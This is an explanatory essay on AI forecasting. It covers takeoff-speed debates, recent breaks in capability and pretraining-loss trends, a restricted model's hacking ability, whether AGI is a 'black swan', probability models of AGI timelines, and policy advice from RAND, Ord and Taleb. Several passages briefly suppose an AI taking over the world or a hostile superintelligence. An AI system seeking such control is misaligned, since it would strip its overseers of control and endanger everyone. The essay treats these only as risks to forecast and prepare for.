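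Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff requires growth of about 19% a year over those four years. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* similarly distinguishes a discontinuous takeoff from one that is continuous but very fast. Someone can therefore reject sudden jumps and still expect superintelligence soon after AGI.

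Yudkowsky's side relies heavily on human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, yet only humans have built cities and rockets. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes the argument that general intelligence may likewise have a critical threshold, like a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added". AI could cross this threshold without improving itself, although self-improvement could make the jump bigger.

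Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving in forests, not for building rockets, so it left easy improvements in other abilities untouched until something changed. AI companies work hard on the abilities that customers pay for, and they are likely to find and sell a nearly complete system long before they find the last missing piece.

AI Impacts' results partly support him. Jumps were several times more common in features of products, such as the size of ships, than in other measures, and people often weren't trying very hard to improve those features. But inventors did try hard to send messages across the Atlantic faster, and the first telegraph cable still caused one of the ten largest jumps.

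Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble agreeing in advance on what would count as evidence. A four-year doubling of the economy would be strong evidence for Christiano's view, but the absence of such a doubling proves little until takeoff has happened. Yudkowsky had said that regulation could keep AI's economic effects small until very late. AI's small effect on GDP so far is what he expected, but it is also consistent with Christiano's view, which doesn't require a large effect yet.

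Yudkowsky and Christiano both forecast whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky's probability was more than twice Christiano's. Christiano wrote in 2022 that if AI succeeded, he might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He also wrote that Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit, meaning that the result should double the odds that Yudkowsky was right. Doubling the odds would raise 30% to about 46%, so Christiano's possible increase to 50% was about the right size.

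AI won gold in July 2025, so Yudkowsky earned his bit. The result came early but wasn't much of a jump. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, one short of gold, though they took up to three days on some problems. In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 35 within the normal time limits. Neither solved the sixth and hardest problem, which Christiano had separately given AI a 4% chance of solving. A forecast of smooth but faster progress would have done better than either man's.

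### The break in 2024

Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many tests of AI, has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. This was when companies began to sell reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to rely more on reinforcement learning.

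In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability. On three of them, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models began with a jump above the other line and rose two to three times as fast.

The index gives a rough estimate of the jump's size. It rose by 13.7 points between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, or about 6.3 points a year. Seven months later, in December 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored ten points higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro. That gain would have taken 19 months at the old pace, so o1 was about a year ahead of the earlier trend. The faster pace since then has mattered more than the jump, because it adds to the lead every year.

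The fourth measure, which gives a model only five attempts at a programming problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI had only about a year of results on this measure from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. But if the gains come mainly from letting a model work longer and use tools, the acceleration may be smaller on tests where those don't help.

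Part of the speed-up in time horizons could also come from the way METR measures them. A steadily improving model would move quickly through the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, and the best models passed through it between 2023 and early 2025. This can't explain the break in Epoch AI's index, which doesn't depend on how long people take to complete tasks.

The industry-wide trend also combines companies that sped up at different times. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page begun in 2024, that the 2024 break was in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models kept improving at their old pace until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, and the leading models' rate of improvement did not quadruple.

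OpenAI sped up in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have been the reason. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. If so, METR's estimate that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic may overstate AI's contribution. The timing fits this explanation, but it also fits AI's growing role in research, and public scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

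### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into an index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

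Mythos Preview showed a modest jump in the ability to exploit known software flaws. Epoch AI couldn't tell whether it was also much better at finding flaws. Among 21 large organisations, reports of serious flaws in May were 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so much of the increase may reflect people looking harder. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

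A few months' lead can still matter a lot in practice. The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on single challenges but "significant improvement" on multi-step simulated attacks, as one would expect from the fifty-step example. Mythos Preview could often turn a flaw into full control of a program, which earlier models could rarely do.

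In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz didn't think Mythos Preview broke the trend, given its size and the time since earlier models, but he thought it had crossed a threshold at which AI hacking became frightening. Claude Mythos 5, which followed in June, was only modestly better on these tests, so Mythos Preview looks more like a single step up than the start of faster progress.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

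The sharpest recent break is in pretraining loss. After each piece of text, a model gives a probability to every possible next piece. If it gave $p_i$ to the one that actually came next, its average loss over $N$ pieces is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i,$$

so a lower loss means better predictions. In November 2026 Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published this figure for OpenAI's models, arguing that companies could use it to set shared safety limits. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.

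Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to METR's plot of 13 of these models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls more in nine months than it did in five years at the old one. By that measure, this break is far larger than the one in 2024 or Mythos Preview's lead. It is a steeper slope, although there are too few models after February to rule out a jump followed by slower progress.

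OpenAI may have been catching up. The LessWrong user gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) notes that the company had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that Brockman described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That would make the old slope unusually flat and the new one unusually steep. Over the whole period since 2022, the fall averages between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, only about twice the old slope.

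The shape of the curve might also be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord worries about this. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text. The loss for Anthropic's models has also fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear.

Even if the break is real, it hasn't produced a matching break in what models can do. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's ability index bends at that point. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work things out, a difference that loss doesn't measure.

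Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable with little change in its loss. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on the capabilities index and GPT-4o 127. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to limit AI progress, because it leaves out reinforcement learning. A company could hold its models' loss steady and still release a much more capable model.

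The next few models should help to explain the break in OpenAI's loss trend. If the company was using up two years of delayed improvements, its loss should soon fall more slowly again. If AI is now finding better ways to train AI, the loss could keep falling at the new rate or faster, and the ability indexes would probably start to rise faster too.

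## Whether AGI is a black swan

Some people call AGI a "black swan", usually meaning that nobody can predict when it will arrive. Nassim Taleb's definition is much narrower, and AGI doesn't fit it well because people have been predicting AGI for decades. Its timing, form and effects could still surprise nearly everyone.

### What Taleb means

Taleb sets three conditions for a black swan in *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to his 2007 book *The Black Swan*. The event must be a surprise, because "nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility"; it must have an extreme impact; and people must make up explanations afterwards that make it look predictable. His examples include the First World War, the spread of the internet and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

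In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb (2008) illustrates the surprise with a turkey that someone feeds every day for 1,000 days. Each meal adds to its evidence that humans care about its welfare, so its confidence is highest on the day before they kill it. More data of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because nothing bad had happened on any of the 1,000 days.

Whether an event is a black swan depends on what the observer knows. In Euromoney's *Nassim Taleb's five ways to beat black swans*, Taleb says Christmas is a black swan for the turkey but not for the butcher. The September 11 attacks surprised the victims but not the people who planned them. Taleb thinks the worst misreading of his idea is to look for an "objective" black swan, an event that would be a black swan for everybody.

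Since people can't predict black swans, Taleb advises them to make themselves less vulnerable by keeping savings and spare capacity and not running anything at its limit. On one day in August 2007, Goldman Sachs had 24 times its usual volume of transactions, and Taleb asks whether 29 times would have broken the system. He also advises people to try many things that would do little harm if they failed, so that they can benefit from lucky surprises.

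### McAleese's argument

The fullest attempt to apply the idea to AGI is McAleese's *AGI as a Black Swan Event* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong. He asks what would follow if AGI were a black swan, without asserting that it is, and makes four claims.

McAleese's first claim is that the date would be very hard to predict. He can guess that a stranger is between one and two metres tall because he has seen many people, but there are no past inventions of AGI to base a forecast on. Experts have also been badly wrong about inventions. Ernest Rutherford called atomic power "moonshine" the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and about two years before the first powered flight, Wilbur Wright said it was fifty years away. McAleese concludes that a forecast such as "50% by 2040" should come with a very wide range, and that the real date might still fall outside it.

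These examples show that experts can get the date wrong for an event people have already imagined. Wright was trying to build an aeroplane at the time, and H. G. Wells had written about atomic bombs in a 1914 novel.

McAleese also claims that AGI's effects would be hard to predict, and warns against detailed stories about them, which is good advice whether or not AGI is a black swan. Each added detail makes a story less likely. An AGI that takes over the world is less likely than an AGI of any kind, and one that also turns the world into paperclips is less likely still, although the paperclips make the story more memorable.

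He also argues that the impact could be extreme. One effect of AI could outweigh all the others, just as the richest person in a town may own more than everyone else there combined. He suggests this effect could be human extinction, permanent control of the world by a single system, or digital minds.

Finally, he claims that past experience would be of little use, and that people who say society has coped with automation before are reasoning like the turkey. This is a fair warning about AGI's effects, but it goes too far if it also covers AI's abilities, because forecasters who extended the recent trend in benchmark scores did better than those who expected it to slow down.

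The main problem with McAleese's comparison, which he acknowledges, is that AGI is a "known unknown", something people know they don't know much about, whereas black swans are usually unknown unknowns. A commenter on the post objected more bluntly that people have predicted AGI "for ages" and that only its exact shape and timing are unclear.

Few other people use the phrase this way. McAleese told another commenter that he couldn't find many posts on the subject. Lumenova AI (2025), a software company, lists the unexpected emergence of AGI among possible black swans. In a talk published by Walker & Dunlop, the entrepreneur Marc Porat used Taleb's idea to introduce superintelligence, but added that such events build up gradually and only seem to come from nowhere. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2023) uses the term for catastrophes that AI might cause, such as political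 instability, and not for the arrival of AGI.

### Applying the three conditions

Porat's example of a black swan from narrow AI is move 37, which AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a mistake but turned out to be brilliant. It surprised the experts, and they could explain afterwards why it worked, but it changed very little outside Go, so it doesn't meet the condition about impact.

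ChatGPT, which was not narrow, is a better candidate for a black swan. It surprised the public and apparently most AI researchers, and it had a large impact. GPT-3 had been writing fluent text for more than two years, which made ChatGPT easy to explain afterwards but also meant that something in the past had pointed to its possibility. Most forecasters considered the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 a long shot, but survey organisers had already asked when AI would produce such a proof.

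AGI clearly fails Taleb's surprise condition if we take his wording literally. Researchers have predicted dates for it since the 1960s, and companies are deliberately spending enormous sums to build it, whereas Taleb thinks almost no important technology comes from planning. Whether AGI meets the impact condition depends on how it is defined. A system could pass all of Metaculus's tests without transforming the economy, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect even very capable AI to spread slowly.

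The hindsight condition is easy to meet. Forecasters have named dates from 2025 to 2116, so whenever AGI arrives, someone will have predicted roughly the right year. People will probably forget the other forecasts and quote that one as proof that the date was obvious.

Superintelligence would have a more extreme impact, but people have been predicting it for about as long. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the idea back to the historian Henry Adams, who took the rate at which coal extraction doubled, extended the pattern to human thought, and concluded in 1909 that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 1983 the writer Vernor Vinge said he was more certain that a technological singularity would come than of how it would happen, and wrote that the process leading to it "cannot yet be predicted". Someone with this view expects the event but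 could still be astonished by everything about it. A black swan must also seem predictable in hindsight, and if superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to look back on it.

### Surprising to whom, and about what?

Taleb (2004) wrote in *Learning to Expect the Unexpected* that a black swan is "by definition a surprise". The obvious objection to calling AGI a black swan is that people have predicted it for sixty years, so its arrival can't be a surprise.

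One reply is that surprise depends on the observer. An engineer who has spent months testing an unreleased model is like the butcher, while an accountant who last tried a chatbot in 2024 is more like the turkey. AGI could be a black swan for the accountant, but calling it one would describe the accountant's expectations rather than AGI itself. People also can't sincerely call AGI their own future black swan, because they have already thought of it.

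A better reply is that people can expect an event and still be wrong about its date, form or effects. Taleb says many people predicted the First World War but nobody predicted its magnitude. McAleese says nobody predicted the war at all, and points out that bond prices didn't move beforehand. If Taleb is right, the war was a black swan because of its effects, and AGI could be one for the same reason.

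His essay gives another reason to separate the date of AGI from its effects. He distinguishes yes-or-no questions from questions about size, and thinks forecasting is most hopeless for questions about size in areas where extreme cases dominate. "Will AGI exist by 2036?" is a yes-or-no question, while "How much will AGI change the economy?" is about size and has no typical case to use as a guide. A forecaster could therefore get the year of AGI exactly right and be wrong by a factor of a hundred about its effects.

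Expecting a disaster can also prevent it. Taleb argues that if people had taken the risk of the September 11 attacks seriously beforehand, aeroplanes would have had locked, bulletproof cockpit doors and the attacks wouldn't have happened. Expecting AGI may have the opposite effect. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts can speed up development by attracting money and talent. They compare this with Moore's law, which chip companies turned into a schedule because any company that fell behind would lose to competitors.

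### Gray rhinos and grey swans

Two other animals have joined the black swan:

| Term | Beforehand | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Black swan | Hardly anyone thinks it possible | The attacks of 11 September 2001 |
| Grey swan | Rare, but people know it could happen | COVID-19 |
| Gray rhino | Likely and visible, but people ignore it | Climate change |

The policy analyst Michele Wucker coined "gray rhino" for a highly likely but ignored threat (CFA Institute, *Do "Gray Rhinos" Pose a Greater Threat Than Black Swans?*, 2017). Climate change was one of her top five gray rhinos in *Move over black swan here comes the gray rhino* (Carnegie Council, 2016). In GARP's *Swans rhinos and elephants are animating risk debates*, she complains that people keep using "black swan" for crises that came with plenty of warnings. The mistake is convenient because nobody can blame them for failing to prepare for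 something unforeseeable.

Shared Assessments' *Gray Rhino events (see also Black Swan events)* (2020) gives "known unknowns" as another name for gray rhinos and lists disruptive technologies as an example. McAleese calls AGI a black swan but adds the caveat that it is a known unknown, which by this definition makes it a gray rhino.

For *We asked the world's leading experts and employers*, Kelly Monahan (2024) of the freelancing company Upwork asked more than twenty experts from ten industries whether AI's effect on work was a black swan or a gray rhino, a likely threat that people ignore. Many chose the rhino. Monahan favors the rhino because AI has progressed "at a steady clip" since the 1950s, which is hard to reconcile with the failed predictions of the 1960s and 1970s. Her evidence that employers were ignoring the threat is better, since 36% of business leaders didn't believe that generative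 AI would disrupt their workforce and another 12% weren't sure.

AGI doesn't perfectly fit the definition of a gray rhino, which is a highly probable, high-impact threat that people neglect. LEAP's experts gave it an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, but its arrival this decade is much less certain. It also gets plenty of attention, though people neglect to prepare for it. Governments neglect this more than AI companies do.

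The term "grey swan" fits the view that AGI is possible but improbable in the next few years. Cameron Shackell uses it in Stuff's *Could a grey swan event bring down AI* (2025) for rare events that people can foresee but don't adequately prepare for. He applies it to threats to the AI boom, not to AGI itself.

### Can AGI be due in 3 to 10 years and also be a black swan?

Some people call AGI a black swan and also expect it within the advocates' range of 3 to 10 years. Taken literally, these claims conflict, because someone who expects AGI between 2029 and 2036 must think that something points to its possibility. Otherwise, they would have no reason to choose those years over 2060.

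The combination would also be impossible to score. If AGI arrived in 2032, the speaker could point to the range. If it arrived in 2027 or still hadn't arrived by 2045, they could say that black swans can't be predicted.

For someone who is almost certain of the 3-to-10-year range, the black swan would be not having AGI by 2037. Taleb notes that it is also a black swan when something people strongly expect doesn't happen. Investors who have bet everything on AI are exposed to this kind of surprise. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?*, Taleb warned in February 2026 that the rise in AI shares depended too much on a few companies and that investors needed protection against a fall.

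It is consistent to hold a weaker version, that AGI will probably arrive within about ten years but its exact date, its form and especially its effects will surprise most people. This fits the looser definition in Alignment Forum's *Black swans*, which covers events that have a high impact and are hard to predict but aren't necessarily unlikely. Someone who holds this view can still give probabilities, but has to accept that they may turn out to be poor forecasts.

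### Putting numbers on an unknown date

A forecast can say "we don't know when" quite precisely. Suppose AGI has a 7% chance of arriving in any year, provided it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it arrives within $t$ years is

$$P(T \le t) = 1 - 0.93^t.$$

That gives AGI about a 20% chance of arriving within three years and a 50% chance of arriving within about nine and a half. The chance that it hasn't arrived after twenty years is 23%. The chance that it arrives between three and ten years from now is only 32%, although the median is in that range.

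The wording of this forecast strongly affects how people react to it. "About ten years away" sounds like a schedule, while "93% likely not to happen in the coming year" sounds like a reason to relax, though both describe the same odds. In experiments by Taleb and Dan Goldstein, people took risks more readily when told that a disaster strikes "once every thirty years" than when told that it has a 3% chance each year.

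The constant yearly chance doesn't account for anything we might learn. It should rise if AI gets better every year, and fall if investment collapses or governments restrict development. The model also assumes that AGI will arrive eventually, and puts the chance of it not arriving by 2100 at less than 1%, while LEAP's experts put it at 20%.

It also treats 7% as a known quantity. Suppose instead that a forecaster thinks the yearly chance is either 12%, because today's methods are nearly enough, or 2%, because AGI needs a new invention, and finds the two equally plausible. The average is still 7%, but the long-range forecast changes:

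| Years from now | AGI has arrived, if the chance is 7% | AGI has arrived, if it is either 12% or 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 19% |
| 10 | 52% | 45% |
| 20 | 77% | 63% |
| 50 | 97% | 82% |

The median rises from nine and a half years to twelve, and the tail gets much fatter. After twenty years without AGI, the forecaster should be about 90% sure that the lower figure was right, and should cut her estimate of the chance that AGI arrives the following year to about 3%.

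Taleb would ask where the 7% came from. He points out that you might need 3,000 days of data to estimate the frequency of an event that happens once in 1,000 days. AGI has never happened, so nobody can measure its yearly chance, and the 7% can only be a judgement. But people still have to make that judgement when they plan, even if they don't give a number. A government that starts a ten-year retraining programme, for example, is betting that AI won't make the new skills worthless before the programme ends.

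### Ord's wide range

Toby Ord says the best short answer to when AGI will arrive is "we don't know". In his July 2026 interview with Wiblin, he still gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the speed of scientific progress. His 80% range runs from about three years to more than a hundred.

The constant 7% gives a much narrower 80% range, from about 1.5 to 32 years. The forecast that mixes 12% and 2% gives a range of 1.5 to 80 years, which is closer to Ord's. His long tail makes sense if he is unsure both what kind of problem AGI is and how fast people are solving it.

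He gives several reasons for that doubt. AI keeps mastering tests that once looked like the last obstacle, and nobody knows how many kinds of ability it still lacks. Companies have increased computing power partly by spending more and taking over chips that had other uses, and they can't keep doing either at the same rate. If enormous growth in computing power hasn't produced AGI by the mid-2030s, that will be evidence that AGI needs a new idea. But he also can't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

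Ord worries that politicians will take "we don't know" as permission to assume whichever date suits them. He compares AGI to a volcano near a town. If some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more, the town needs an evacuation plan now and should also start building earthworks to divert the lava from a later eruption.

He therefore thinks governments should prepare for an early arrival while also working on treaties and institutions that take a decade to build. Slow projects can be worthwhile even if AGI might arrive before they are finished. If AGI has a 7% chance of arriving each year, there is about a 30% chance that it arrives before a five-year project ends. That is a serious risk, but a project with ten times the impact of a quick one would easily make up for it.

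### RAND's advice and Taleb's

Sarma and colleagues at RAND also tell governments not to wait for agreement on a date. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first settling its probability, and RAND wants officials to use AGI forecasts in the same way, to choose which situations to plan for. (Language models did most of the drafting of this advice, while the researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

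Some measures are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as hiring technical experts, testing AI systems and tracking their progress. Others depend on the timing, such as strict near-term safety rules, which make sense only if AGI is close, or waiting to see what happens to jobs, which makes sense only if it isn't. For measures that depend on timing, RAND wants governments to decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider. On security, governments should act when a dangerous ability first exists. They can wait for actual job losses before helping workers, provided they have already built the system for delivering that help.

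Two of RAND's suggested triggers are AI completing software projects that take several weeks, and AI automating more than half of AI research. The first may be close. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon was about a working week in September 2026, and if the recent pace continues, some model will reach two weeks around January. But these figures are for well-defined tasks at a 50% success rate, so officials could argue for a year about whether such a model meets the trigger. RAND warns against triggers that set off an automatic response, because AI has already passed several remarkable milestones without much change in policy.

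Taleb disagrees with a central part of this, scenario analysis, which he calls a "sucker's method". In an interview quoted in *Taleb on the Limitations of Risk Management* (Schneier, 2008), he says that people overestimate the chance of the scenarios they examine and neglect the rest. His example is the Maginot Line, which France built after the First World War to stop another German invasion. A reader of Schneier's blog replied that the line worked where it stood, and that the Germans came through a forest the French had thought impassable. The reply supports Taleb's point about neglected scenarios.

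McAleese sides with RAND. He thinks resilience alone won't work for AGI and that people should imagine as many scenarios as they can to turn unknown unknowns into known ones.

In *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects of the Office of Financial Research*, his 2011 testimony to a US congressional committee, Taleb opposed a new office for measuring financial risks. He argued that forecasts make people take bigger risks even when they know the forecasts are unreliable. In one experiment he cited, German judges who rolled a high number on dice before sentencing gave 50% longer sentences. He preferred simple, hard rules that don't depend on probabilities, and wanted bankers to pay for their own mistakes.

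He was talking about banks, but the same principles could be applied to AI policy. The government would make AI companies liable for the harm they cause, and require hospitals, power grids and payment systems to keep working if their AI failed. It wouldn't fund better AGI forecasts, although RAND strongly favours doing so. RAND and Ord could support most of this policy, since none of it depends on when AGI arrives.

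Resilience has a limit, though, because a country can recover from a failed bank or a week without electricity but might not get a second chance with a hostile superintelligence. For risks of that kind, Taleb has a stricter rule that requires proof of safety rather than proof of danger, just as nobody needs evidence that a gun is loaded before refusing to play Russian roulette. A government that applied this rule would forbid companies to build superintelligence until they could show that it was safe, which is close to the moratorium Ord wants. The government could do so without forecasting when superintelligence would otherwise arrive, but it would still need to recognise a dangerous system before someone finished building it.
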